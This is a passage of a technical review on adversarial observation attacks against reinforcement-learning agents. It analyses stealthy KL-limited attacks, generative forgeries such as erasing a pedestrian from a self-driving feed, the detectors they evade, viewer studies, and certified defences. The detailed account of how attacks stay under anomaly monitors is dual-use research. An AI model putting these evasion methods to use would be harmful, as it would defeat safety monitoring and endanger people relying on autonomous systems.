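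When Franzmeyer and colleagues ran this example on a computer, the attack used all the divergence the limit allowed, up to the unrestricted attack's divergence, which they put at about 0.11. This is about half the 0.23 calculated above. Their program may have averaged over the two observations instead of adding them, but the pattern matches the theory either way.

### A large norm with zero divergence

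The cart-and-pole task gives a more realistic example of a perfect attack. In the usual simulator, each of the four readings starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, with positive and negative values equally likely. Franzmeyer and colleagues' attacker first reports the true starting values with their signs flipped, then reports the readings that the equations of motion predict from that false start, given the agent's pushes.

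Suppose the true start is (0.04, −0.02, 0.03, 0.01), and the agent is told (−0.04, 0.02, −0.03, −0.01), which is exactly as likely. The perturbation is (−0.08, 0.04, −0.06, −0.02). Its l_infinity norm is 0.08 and its l_2 norm is 0.11, both larger than any single starting value. The perturbation then grows, because the agent balances the reported pole very well but its pushes are wrong for the real one, which falls. By the time the real pole leans 12 degrees, where the simulator ends the episode, the reported angle is wrong by about 0.2 radians. On average the agent kept the real pole up for 30 steps instead of 500.

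The divergence is zero throughout because the starting observations have their usual distribution and every later one follows from the one before, so no test on the trajectory can do better than guessing. A program with the simulator's equations can detect the constant error of 0.01 radians in the previous section after one step, but no program can detect this perturbation, although its l_infinity norm is 20 times as large. In this environment, the norm ranks the two perturbations in the wrong order of detectability.

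This happens because a norm depends on how the attacker pairs each true observation with a false one, while KL divergence depends only on the false observations taken together, as a collection of trajectories. The attacker can change the pairing completely without changing the collection, for instance by swapping every left-leaning start with a right-leaning one.

### What an automatic detector flagged

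Franzmeyer and colleagues compared attacks on four simulated tasks (the cart and pole, a pendulum, a hopping robot and the running robot HalfCheetah). They used a detector by Haider and colleagues that learns what ordinary episodes look like and gives each step an anomaly score. A CUSUM rule added up these scores, with a threshold that flagged about 3% of untouched episodes. The table compares two attacks, both with a norm budget of 0.05 on normalised readings. One of them also had to keep its divergence low. The scores in the table are the agent's returns.

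| Task | Untouched: flagged | Score | Norm-bounded: flagged | Score | KL-limited: flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 3.2% | 500 | 80.5% | 9 | 1.5% | 13 |
| Pendulum | 3.2% | −189 | 76.3% | −797 | 0% | −524 |
| Hopper | 2.8% | 958 | 87.4% | 144 | 0% | 209 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% | 2,595 | 100% | −1,571 | 0% | −181 |

For the cart and pole, the detector separates the norm-bounded attack from ordinary episodes with a d-prime of about 2.7, but it cannot separate the KL-limited attack from them at all. Both attacks ruined the agent's performance within the same norm budget, which is strong evidence that the budget is a poor guide to whether a detector will flag an attack. A further norm-bounded attack supports the same conclusion. It lowered the agent's score by only 15 of 500 points, but the detector flagged 87% of the episodes.

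Staying hidden limits the damage an attacker can do. HalfCheetah's score fell much less under the KL-limited attack than under the norm-bounded one, although the robot still stopped making any progress. The perfect attacks, which had no tight norm budget, reduced the hopping robot's score only from 958 to 679. Across the four tasks, the detector flagged between 2.9% and 3.1% of episodes under perfect attacks. This matches the rates for untouched episodes, as expected when the detector's false-alarm and missed-detection rates sum to one.

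The other results call for caution because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the divergence limit in each task to the sensitivity of this detector but made no such adjustment for the norm-bounded attack. The low detection rates therefore show that an attack can evade a known detector, which is a weaker claim than being undetectable. Gilmer and colleagues' question about whether the attacker or the defender moves first applies here too.

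Second, several of the detection rates for attacked episodes are too low. If attacked and untouched trajectories had the same distribution, the detector would flag both equally often, but it flagged 3.1% of untouched HalfCheetah episodes and none of the attacked ones. Each rate comes from 1,000 episodes, so the difference is about 31 against 0, which is very unlikely to be chance. The attacked episodes look less anomalous to the detector than untouched ones, and a monitor that also treated unusually low anomaly scores as a warning might catch some of them. For the cart and pole, episode length is a simpler explanation. Attacked episodes last about 13 steps and untouched ones 500, so the detector has far more time to raise a false alarm in an untouched episode.

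A combined score for damage and detection gave the attacker zero for any episode that the detector flagged. Norm-bounded attacks scored close to zero on this measure. Scoring attacks this way assumes that an alarm undoes the harm. A pole that falls after nine steps leaves little time to act on an alarm, so the combined score probably overstates how useful detection is against short attacks.

### What people noticed

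The ten-viewer study cited earlier also included KL-limited attacks. The participants, all graduate-level students, compared the introductory videos with 18 pendulum clips of 100 frames each and 24 cart-and-pole clips of 10 frames each. The norm budget was 0.2, the level at which the automatic detector had flagged every episode of the norm-bounded attacks on these two tasks.

| Clips | Pendulum: called different | Cart and pole: called different | Both |
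|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Norm-bounded | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| KL-limited | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |

Participants called a third of the untouched clips different, so the hit rates mean little without a correction. D-prime corrects for this by subtracting the z-score of the false-alarm rate from that of the hit rate. For the norm-bounded attack, it is z(0.814) − z(0.342), or about 1.3. For the KL-limited attack, it is −0.05, effectively zero. The second norm-bounded attack, shown only with the cart and pole, also has a d-prime of 1.3.

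The first of these results is convincing because a gap of 47 points is far too large to be due to chance, even in a small study. The gap is larger for the pendulum, where d-prime is 2.3. People found the norm-bounded attack harder to spot on the cart and pole (d-prime 0.8), perhaps because ten frames of 0.02 seconds each show only a fifth of a second of motion.

The second result is much less certain, because a study has to be large to show that people *cannot* see a difference. The percentages fit nine respondents rather than ten. With six clips of each kind per task, nine people give 54 answers, and 17 of 54 is 31.5%. Ten people would give 60 answers, and no whole number out of 60 is 31.5%. The other percentages also fit 54 answers. The margins of error are wrong too, since each is exactly a third of its percentage. Dividing each percentage by the square root of nine would produce these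 margins, but that does not measure how much the answers varied.

With 108 answers for each kind of clip, people called KL-limited clips different 2 percentage points less often than untouched clips, with a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. They may therefore have called KL-limited clips different up to 11 points more often, which would be a d-prime of about 0.3. Even this margin is optimistic, because it treats 108 answers from nine people as independent. Franzmeyer and colleagues correctly report that they could not reject the hypothesis of equal rates, but it does not follow that participants were unable to distinguish the clips, as they also conclude.

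A d-prime of 0.3 for one short clip would matter to an operator who watches all day. If each clip gave an independent impression, a dozen would raise d-prime to about 1. The clips in the study also came from a version of the attack with an extra penalty on the largest single deviation from the expected observation, so they may have looked smoother than those from the version tested on the automatic detector.

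### Observers with other evidence

A small KL divergence is *sufficient* for an attack to go unnoticed by any observer who has only the trajectory. Unlike any distance between single observations, a given KL limit also bounds how accurately such an observer can detect the attack, and the bound is the same in every task. With a limit of 0.02 nats, a test with equal error rates is right at most 55% of the time, whether the task is playing Pong, balancing a pole or running a power grid.

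Statistical indistinguishability is not necessary for a change to go unnoticed, at least by people. A constant error of a thousandth of a degree in the pole's angle produces an infinite divergence in a deterministic simulator, but no human viewer would notice it. The limit applies to a perfect monitor with the exact equations and unlimited computing power. Real monitors are worse, so an attacker can exceed the limit without being detected.

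The guarantee also ends as soon as the observer has any other evidence. Someone in the room with the cart can see the pole lying flat while the screen shows it upright, and a second sensor outside the attacker's control would reveal the same thing. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept this and conclude that defenders should protect some channels, which they call reality feedback channels, against interference. A monitor may also have only some of the readings. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* calculates one divergence for a detector that has all the measurements and others for detectors that have only some. Leaving out measurements can never increase the divergence, so the same attack may be hidden from one detector and obvious to another.

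Rewards can also provide evidence of an attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that a deployed agent receives no external rewards and can only infer them from its observations, which the attacker controls. Russo and Proutiere make a similar assumption. It is reasonable for many systems, because a warehouse robot, for example, gets no score after each step. Franzmeyer and colleagues add that rewards, when they do arrive, are often rare or late. But their own experiments depend heavily on the assumption. The simulator ends an episode when the real pole falls, so a monitor that knew this rule would see the imaginary pole still upright when the episode stopped and would catch the perfect attack every time.

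The attacker must also know the rules of the environment to follow them, and in the experiments it was given the exact rules. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that have no model of their environment. Its detector tracks deviations from the Bellman equation, under which the value of a state should equal the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The paper proves that, given enough time, the detector will find an attack with high probability and without false alarms, even if the attacker switches the attack on and off. The proof requires what the paper calls an "information advantage". Some such condition is unavoidable, because an attack with zero divergence leaves nothing in the observations to detect.

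### From divergence back to distance

KL divergence is much harder to calculate than a norm, which requires only two observations. Calculating the divergence requires the probability of whole trajectories under attack, which means averaging over all the true states that could have produced each false observation. Franzmeyer and colleagues quote a result that the error of one standard method for estimating such probabilities shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)) for N samples of d numbers each.

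Halving this error takes 4 times as many samples for the four readings of the cart and pole, and about 38 times as many for the 17 readings of their largest task. For a single game frame of 84 by 84 pixels, the factor has more than 500 digits. That factor overstates the problem for games, because the pixels of a Pong frame depend on the positions of a few objects, which a good model could exploit. Still, nobody can measure the divergence for images without first trusting a model of which images are likely.

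In their main experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore used a stand-in. They took the squared l_2 distance between the observation shown to the agent and the one predicted from the previous observation and action, averaged over the last 50 steps:

average of ‖o_t − predicted o_t‖²

So a norm appears again, but it measures distance from what the agent should expect rather than from the truth. This is why the attack can go far from the truth and still pass.

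The stand-in is exact in one case. If the environment adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each reading, a constant shift away from the prediction has a divergence of ‖shift‖²/(2σ²) per step. For a shift of 0.1σ this is 0.005 nats, the figure for the cart's position sensor earlier. Outside that case the two can come apart:

- In a deterministic environment, the slightest deviation from the prediction has an infinite divergence but only a tiny squared distance.
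- In a noisy environment, an attacker who always shows exactly the predicted value has a distance of zero. But the usual noise has vanished from the readings, and a monitor could notice that at once.
- The distance ignores how episodes start. In the one-step example, where there is nothing to predict, it would be zero for the attack that always reports the wrong state.

The second case might help to explain why the detector flagged so few of the attacked episodes, though the published results cannot settle it.

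Pixel norms also have their usual problems when observations are images. An l_2 limit loose enough to allow faint noise would still let an attacker erase the Pong ball, even though the ball does not vanish in mid-flight in an ordinary game.

The frame-by-frame adaptation by Wang and colleagues can use LPIPS instead of l_2 to measure the distance from the predicted frame, but LPIPS also gives small objects very little weight. Both distances depend on how good the prediction is. If the model that predicts the next frame tends to blur the ball, the attacker is penalized for a frame that shows the ball sharply but not for one that blurs it.

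## Realistic observations that change what a scene means

Limits on KL divergence are hard to apply to camera images. Sun and colleagues set a looser requirement for their attack, SHIFT (NeurIPS 2025). A false frame should look like one the environment could have produced, even if it differs from the actual scene.

The main example is a self-driving car approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on it. SHIFT uses an image generator trained on ordinary episodes to predict the next frame from the last few, and steers it towards frames on which the agent will act badly. SHIFT-O continues from the true frames, removing the pedestrian and leaving the rest of the street unchanged. SHIFT-I continues from its own earlier false frames and shows the car already past the crossing. In both cases, driving on is the right choice for the scene the agent sees, but the car hits the pedestrian in the real street.

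### Five definitions

Sun and colleagues treat each frame as a state. Let s be the true frame, ŝ the frame the attacker shows instead, and o_i the frame the agent received at step i.

- **Valid state:** S* = {s : d_π(s) > 0 for some policy π}, where d_π(s) is how often policy π visits s. A frame is valid if some way of driving would produce it.
- **Realistic state:** min over s′ in S* of ‖ŝ − s′‖₂ ≤ δ₁. The frame is close to some valid frame, which need not be the true one.
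- **Semantic change:** D(ŝ) contains some s′ ≠ s, where D(ŝ) is the set of valid frames nearest to ŝ. The frame most resembles a scene other than the true one.
- **History alignment:** Pr(S_t ∈ D(ŝ_t) | o_{t−k}, …, o_{t−1}) > 0, where S_t is the true frame at step t. Judging by the last k frames that the agent received, the scene in ŝ_t could have come next.
- **Trajectory faithfulness:** ‖o_{t−k} − s_{t−k}‖₂ + … + ‖o_{t−1} − s_{t−1}‖₂ ≤ δ₂. The last k frames that the agent received were close to the true ones.

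For history alignment and faithfulness, one first replaces each frame the agent received with the nearest valid frame. Applied to the driving example, the definitions give these results:

| Camera feed | Realistic | Semantic change | History-aligned | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 15/255 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian painted out | Yes | Yes | Not when she vanishes | Mostly |
| Crossing already behind the car | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

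The noisy feed passes the last two tests because the nearest valid frame is the true one, and replacing the noisy frame with it removes the noise.

Painting out the pedestrian breaks history alignment because people do not vanish between one frame and the next. Sun and colleagues call this feed aligned in a caption but concede "imperfect historical alignment" in their discussion. The mismatch with earlier frames is brief, however, because they set k to 4. Four frames later, the history that the definition uses no longer includes her, and only a monitor that keeps a longer history would still detect her disappearance.

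### The charge against norm bounds

Sun and colleagues argue that norm-bounded noise is too visible and too weak. At an l_infinity bound of 15/255, the noise in their street picture is easy to see, yet the pedestrians stay where they were. They say fainter noise does little against a strong defence.

The claim about visibility is based on the printed picture. It is still very plausible, because people flagged most of the bird photographs at about half that bound.

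The claim about the pedestrians holds for the l_infinity norm but not for norms in general. Under the l_infinity bound, no pixel may change by more than 15 grey levels, so a pedestrian who differs from the road by more than that cannot be fully erased. The agent's frames have 84 by 84 pixels. Suppose a pedestrian covers 24 pixels and differs from the road by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Painting her out has an l_2 norm of about 1.5, while noise of 15/255 on every pixel has an l_2 norm of 4.9, so an l_2 bound that allows the noise also allows the attacker to remove her. Huang and colleagues had already shown that a norm-bounded change can alter content, by drawing a fake Pong ball within an l_1 limit.

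Changing a frame's content matters most against defences that try to recover the true frame, such as DMBP. DMBP copes with noise because enough of the true scene is left, but a clean picture of the wrong scene contains no noise to remove. Sun and colleagues tested DMBP on a Pong agent trained with PPO. Noise of 1/255 reduced the undefended agent's score from 21 to −21, while the defended agent still scored 20.8. SHIFT-O reduced the defended agent's score to −12.3.

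### How much damage the attack did

The main experiments used four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. The attacker had the true frame at every step and knew the agent's policy and defence. The table gives average scores over ten runs for agents with DMBP, next to an ordinary agent's score without an attack.

| Environment | No attack | SHIFT-O, every frame | SHIFT-O, up to a quarter of frames | SHIFT-I, every frame |
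|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −14.0 | −9.8 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 20 | 54 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 240 | 4,300 | 0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −184.8 | 65.4 | −302.0 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 6.2 |

Agents with three defences based on norm bounds did even worse in Pong, where they all scored −20.8 or below when SHIFT-O was applied to every frame. This is strong evidence that resisting norm-bounded noise does not prepare an agent for a false scene.

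The damage varies a good deal, though. Sun and colleagues say that SHIFT lowers returns by more than 50% in various environments, but SHIFT-O lowered the defended Freeway agent's score by only about a third. In Doom, the average score under SHIFT-O was −184.8 with a standard deviation of 232, so some runs went far better than others. Attacking only a quarter of the frames did little harm in either game.

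SHIFT-I still cut the defended agent's score to −20.2 in Pong and 9.4 in AirSim when it used only a quarter of the frames to steer the agent towards a bad action. It also showed false frames in between to keep the false sequence consistent, so far more than a quarter of the frames the agent saw came from the attacker.

### How well the attack was hidden

Sun and colleagues evaluated the frames with computed measures rather than human judges. They compared attacks on a Freeway agent defended by DP-DQN, another defence that cleans up observations with a generative model. They measured realism by how badly an autoencoder trained on ordinary frames reconstructed each frame. They measured history alignment by the Wasserstein distance between consecutive frames, and faithfulness by SSIM and LPIPS relative to the true frame.

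| Attack | Score | Reconstruction error | Wasserstein (× 10⁻³) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| Noise, 15/255 | 29.0 | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.746 | 0.167 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.990 | 0.018 |

Both versions clearly do more damage than the noise. The paper also says that both are stealthier than the other attacks on every measure, but these figures do not support that. By SSIM and LPIPS, SHIFT-I is farther from the true frames than noise of 1/255. The Wasserstein distances of SHIFT and the faint noise are too close, given how much they vary, to tell which is smaller.

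SHIFT's reconstruction errors, which look like its best result, may be a weakness. The comparison gives no error for untouched frames, so it has to be estimated. Three kinds of norm-bounded attack at 1/255 all have errors of about 3.5. Noise that faint has an l_2 norm of at most 0.33 and can account for little of that error, so untouched frames probably have an error of around 3. If so, SHIFT's frames are easier to reconstruct than untouched ones, and a monitor that flagged unusually low errors might catch them. A detector likewise rated Franzmeyer and colleagues' attacked episodes as less anomalous than untouched ones.

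Such low errors would not be surprising, because SHIFT uses the same autoencoder to adjust its frames until they are easy to restore. An autoencoder may also blur or drop small objects. A true frame with a distant pedestrian would then have a higher error, and so score worse, than a false frame without her.

The Wasserstein distance measures how much the picture changes from one frame to the next, which is little evidence of whether the change is possible. A frozen feed would have a distance of zero even while the car was moving. Rotating every Freeway frame by 1° gives a distance of 0.80, slightly better than either version of SHIFT, although no ordinary frame is tilted.

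SHIFT-O's frames are closer to the true frames than any other attack's, as measured by SSIM and LPIPS, yet they made the agent choose a different action 23% of the time. In one Freeway example, the attack adds a car, which slows the agent down. Someone following the game would see the car immediately if they could compare the frame with the true one. The car barely changes the SSIM and LPIPS scores because both metrics average over the whole picture, so good scores are weak evidence that a frame is faithful.

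Sun and colleagues also tried automatic detectors, two of which tracked the Wasserstein distance between consecutive frames. One raised an alarm after three abnormal frames in a row, and the other was a CUSUM test. Both flagged every norm-bounded attack at 15/255, and neither flagged SHIFT. But neither detector flagged the rotated or shifted frames either, and the paper gives no false-alarm rates. These detectors respond to large changes between consecutive frames, and a pedestrian vanishing from a street scene may not cause one.

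The third detector, DIRE, detects generated images. It flagged at least 95% of the generator's ordinary output but less than 5% of SHIFT's frames. Sun and colleagues had trained it on clean frames and ordinary generated ones but not on SHIFT's, so the attacker had the advantage of facing a detector that had not adapted to the attack.

These stealth tests cover only attacks on every frame. When SHIFT-O attacks only some frames, the true frames appear in between, so the pedestrian could flicker in and out of the feed. That would make this version of the attack the easiest to notice.

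### What the definitions let through

#### Trivial changes of meaning

Sun and colleagues write about changes to "decision-relevant semantics", but under their formula any other valid frame counts as such a change. Moving a cloud in the street scene would count, and so would showing a Pong score of 3 instead of 2, although the agent should play the same way at either score.

The formula even seems to count rotation as a change in meaning, although they argue that rotating a Pong frame preserves its meaning because the ball and paddles keep their relative positions. Rotating the frame by 3° moves a ball that is 40 pixels from the centre by about two pixels. The nearest valid frame then probably has the ball in its new place, so by the definition the meaning has changed.

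Requiring a different best action would fit the purpose better. If a*(s) is the best action in scene s, the condition would be a*(s′) ≠ a*(s), where s′ is the scene that the false frame most resembles. Moving a cloud does not meet this condition, but removing the pedestrian does, because the car should brake in one scene and drive on in the other. The share of steps on which the agent acts differently cannot replace this condition, because an agent can also act differently when it misreads a frame. For example, that share was 27% for Freeway frames rotated by 1°, higher than for SHIFT-O.

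One could also measure how much a change alters a scene's meaning. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) does this for changes made to the environment itself before an episode starts. It limits them by D(s, ŝ) ≤ ε, where researchers choose the distance D to suit the task. Under such a distance, a missing pedestrian could count as a large change and a moved cloud as none, but researchers have to decide this for every task.

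#### A pixel norm in a new place

Realism is still measured by l_2 distance, now to the nearest valid frame instead of the true one, so it can still miss changes to small objects. In the simplified game frame with a four-pixel ball, adding a second ball is a change with an l_2 norm of 2.0, while noise of 8/255 has a norm of 2.6. Any δ₁ large enough to accept the noise also accepts a frame with two balls, even though the game never has two.

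Faithfulness is also an l_2 distance, and it ranks the street pictures in the wrong order for safety. By the figures above, painting out the pedestrian moves a frame only about a third as far from the truth as noise of 15/255 does. The sum also stops at the previous step, so the first false frame always passes.

#### Possible, but not probable

A frame is history-aligned if it has any nonzero chance of coming next. Suppose one crossing in five has a pedestrian on it, and the feed shows 20 empty crossings in a row. Any one crossing could be empty, but the chance that all 20 are is about 1%. A limit on KL divergence would account for this growing evidence, but history alignment does not.

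The definition also leaves out the agent's actions. When SHIFT-I steers the agent, it generates the next observation from a history that omits the agent's last action, so it can show the result of an action the agent did not take. For example, the car may brake while the feed shows it still moving. A monitor that records the agent's actions could detect this mismatch, just as it could detect a replayed recording.

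#### Is there a trilemma?

Sun and colleagues say that existing attacks achieve at most two of semantic change, history alignment and faithfulness, and they call this a fundamental trilemma. That is a fair summary of the attacks they tested, but their definitions don't rule out achieving all three. Suppose the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the feed never shows her. No one vanishes between frames, an empty crossing is a plausible next frame, and the rest of the street is accurate. All three conditions hold as long as δ₂ is large enough to allow one small figure to be missing. Sun and colleagues also describe finding a better combination of the three as an open problem, which fits the evidence better than calling the trilemma fundamental.

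### Realistic attacks on classifiers

Researchers had looked for realistic images outside norm bounds for years before SHIFT, mostly to fool image classifiers. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the norm limit and generated pictures from scratch. They chose a class, searched for likely pictures of that class that a classifier mislabeled, and had people confirm that the pictures belonged to it. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) also used a generator to limit its search to realistic images.

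Other attacks start from an existing picture. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) changes a picture's colours and textures so that it looks natural but is far from the original in l_p norm. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) replaces geometric distance with a learned model of which changes keep the meaning. For instance, a handwritten digit stays the same digit when it is moved or stretched.

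Like SHIFT, these attacks are designed to be realistic, but they all require people and the classifier to disagree about the picture. Fazlija and colleagues' definition requires that people still give the picture its original label and that the classifier give it a different one.

SHIFT's street scene meets neither condition. People would say that the false frame shows an empty crossing, and the agent interprets it the same way. The harm comes from the frame being false, so a person steering the car remotely from the same feed would also drive on. SHIFT is therefore closer to forgery than to the usual adversarial example.

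Training is a limited defense against realistic observations that change what a scene means. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* reports that training a network on its adversarial pictures made the network more accurate on ordinary ones. That is possible because each picture still has a correct label. An agent can't learn the same way from a perfect picture of an empty crossing, because driving on is the correct response to that picture. Training it to brake there would make it brake at every empty crossing. To tell that the crossing is actually occupied, it needs evidence from outside the frame, such as earlier frames or a second sensor.

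The earlier work also gives reason to doubt claims of realism that have not been tested on viewers. The colour attack in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* was meant to look natural, but it is one of the six attacks that failed Fazlija and colleagues' test. Three of the other five use image generators of the same broad type as SHIFT's.

### Can a missing pedestrian be imperceptible?

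A passenger who compares the screen with the view through the windscreen would notice that a pedestrian is missing. If the passenger is looking at a phone instead, the attack succeeds because nobody checked. Trajectory faithfulness is supposed to matter for observers with some knowledge of the truth, yet a small l_2 distance is least reassuring for them, because they would accept a slightly darker picture much more readily than a missing pedestrian.

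Whether someone who has only the feed would notice that a pedestrian is missing depends on what the feed has already shown. If she disappeared halfway across, an attentive viewer has a good chance of noticing, because they can compare the picture with the scene a moment earlier. If she never appeared, the viewer has no earlier view of her to compare with, and their d-prime for the attack is zero as long as empty crossings turn up about as often as usual and the picture has no flaws.

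Gilmer and colleagues would class a feed without her as a non-suspicious input rather than an indistinguishable perturbation. They similarly argue that an undisguised face matters as a starting point only if the guard saw it before the disguise went on. Anyone who compared SHIFT's changed frame with the original could tell them apart, but an observer with only the feed may not notice the change. It would therefore be clearer to say that SHIFT's changes can go *unnoticed* than to call them imperceptible.

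A viewer study could settle whether SHIFT's own frames reach this standard. People would watch short clips from the feed, some untouched, some with the pedestrian missing throughout and some in which she vanishes partway through, and say which had been altered. Failing to find a difference would not be enough to show that the changes go unnoticed, just as it was not in Franzmeyer and colleagues' study of nine or ten viewers. Fazlija and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which assumes that people can tell the difference and rejects that assumption only if the data show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance fixed in advance. The study should also test both the small grey frames that the agent receives and the full camera picture, which an operator would probably watch. In the small frames, a distant pedestrian may be a smudge whose absence nobody would notice, but a badly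 painted patch of road is much easier to see in the full picture.

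## What norm bounds are still good for

Norm bounds can be useful, mainly because the set of observations they allow has a simple shape, such as a cube under l_infinity. Researchers can calculate how an agent behaves over the whole set, which is much harder for the set of realistic street scenes or the set of attacks with a small KL divergence. But a norm bound does not show that a change will go unnoticed, unless the bound is so small that rounding erases the change.

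### Guarantees that cover every change

Testing an agent against known attacks shows only that those attacks fail. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences against adversarial examples that turned out weaker than reported once other researchers tried better attacks. A certificate avoids this problem because it proves that no change within the bound alters the agent's action, including changes nobody has found yet. Calculating exactly how large a change a network can withstand is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Certificates therefore use estimates that can be too low but not too high.

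One such method is interval bound propagation, which *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) applies to radios that learn to avoid jamming. It replaces each reading s with the interval from s − ε to s + ε, then works out layer by layer what range of values the network can produce. Suppose a tiny network balances the pole using two normalised readings, the angle x₁ = 1.0 and its rate of change x₂ = 0.5, both to the right. It calculates

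h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)

and then values a push to the right at 2h₁ − h₂ and a push to the left at h₁ + h₂. On the true readings these values are 3.0 and 1.5, so the agent pushes right. The table shows the ranges under two bounds.

| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| h₁ | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
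| h₂ | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Value of pushing right | 2.3 to 3.4 | 1.6 to 3.8 |
| Value of pushing left | 1.3 to 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.5 |

At ε = 0.1, the lowest possible value of pushing right is above the highest possible value of pushing left, so the agent pushes right whatever the attacker shows it. At ε = 0.2, the agent would still always push right, since the two values are 2.4 and 2.1 at their closest, but the method can't prove this because its computed ranges overlap. The ranges are too wide because the method combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single observation produces both. In a deep network, this error tends to build up from layer to layer.

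Randomised smoothing suits larger networks. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it adds random noise to an input many times and returns the network's most frequent answer. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) adapts it to agents by averaging the value of each action over the noisy observations. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, l and u are the lowest and highest possible values, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the agent's choice cannot change as long as the l_2 norm of the perturbation is at most

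R = (σ/2) × [z((Q₁ − l)/(u − l)) − z((Q₂ − l)/(u − l))]

R is the certified radius. Suppose values run from 0 to 10, σ is 0.1, and the averages are 8.4 for pushing right and 5.0 for pushing left. Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.5) is 0, the radius is about 0.05. If every perturbation in an episode stays within the radius for its step, the agent's expected return does not fall.

The function z also gives d-prime, and it appears here for a similar reason. Adding noise to the true observation and to the changed one produces two overlapping clouds of points, with a d-prime of ‖δ‖₂/σ. When this is small, no method can reliably tell which cloud a point came from. That includes the agent's own network, so its average output can't change much. The l_2 norm does measure how easily the two observations can be told apart in this case, but only because the defender has added the noise.

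The averages come from a limited number of noisy samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. *SafeMed-R1* (2025), which certifies a model that reads medical images, therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of how often the top answer wins, so its radius is valid with probability at least 1 − α, for an α chosen in advance.

The noise also makes agents perform worse. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), where several agents must reach their goals without colliding, the largest average certified radius was 0.207. But smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut the success rate to about 65% when there was no attack. The paper therefore recommends deploying the agents without smoothing and treats the radius as a check on how smoothly they respond. This is sensible, but the guarantee then doesn't apply to the agents in use. A radius of 0.207 would also be very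 small for images, since changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by one grey level produces a change with an l_2 norm of 0.33.

Most users don't need every action to stay unchanged, because an agent can often recover from one bad move. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead certifies a minimum reward for a whole episode. It considers every sequence of perturbations within an l_p bound and uses an exponential utility, which scores returns by their risk as well as their average. This guarantee also covers only the smoothed agent.

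### A common budget

Norm bounds also make attacks and defences easier to compare. If one attack changes pixels by up to 2 grey levels and another by up to 20, the second may do more damage only because its changes can be larger. Wang and colleagues avoided this by giving all six of their attacks the same bound of 24/255.

A program can also score such a comparison without human help. Gilmer and colleagues describe the norm ball as a way of extending labels. If a picture is close enough to one that people have labelled a cat, researchers assume it still shows a cat and count any other answer as an error. For agents, the corresponding assumption is that the right action still depends on the true state. Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits show that the assumption about labels fails when the bound is loose.

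Norm bounds also provide a simple check on experiments, because a smaller norm ball fits inside a larger one. An attacker with a bound of 8/255 can do everything that an attacker with a bound of 4/255 can, so an agent should never do better against the 8/255 attacker. When a paper reports that it does, Gilmer and colleagues call this *hardness inversion* and take it as a sign that the search for attacks got stuck. Two attacks that merely look about equally realistic can't be checked this way.

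### Does any real attacker obey the bound?

Gilmer and colleagues object that a rule can be convenient for researchers without describing any real attacker. Malware writers, for example, can rewrite their programs however they like as long as the programs still work. They have no reason to start from a randomly chosen program and change only a few of the features that a detector measures. An attacker could also change nothing and wait for an input that the system already gets wrong, which is easier when a defence lowers ordinary accuracy.

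Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy say they meant norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. This mostly hasn't happened. The best defences come from training directly on the norm-bounded problem and seem not to help against other attacks. Korkmaz found similar evidence in Atari games, where rotating the frames defeated adversarially trained agents.

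The best reply is to drop the claim about attackers and treat failures inside the norm ball as faults. A Pong agent that loses every point when pixels change by one grey level is relying on something unrelated to Pong. This is a defect whether or not anyone could see the change, and fixing it may teach researchers something about how networks learn. Gilmer and colleagues accept much of this. They write that errors found by adversaries are "still just errors" and worth removing if possible, and suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. Goodfellow, a coauthor, adds in a footnote that this kind of basic research may later matter for security too.

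However, it does not follow from the reply that every such fault is worth fixing. Random noise is much less likely than an attacker's search to trigger these failures, so a fix that harms ordinary performance is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough. He et al. provide figures for a rough calculation. In the table, FGSM is the fast attack that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, and AAT is He et al.'s own.

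| Pong agent | No attack | FGSM | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.8 | −20.3 | −21.0 |
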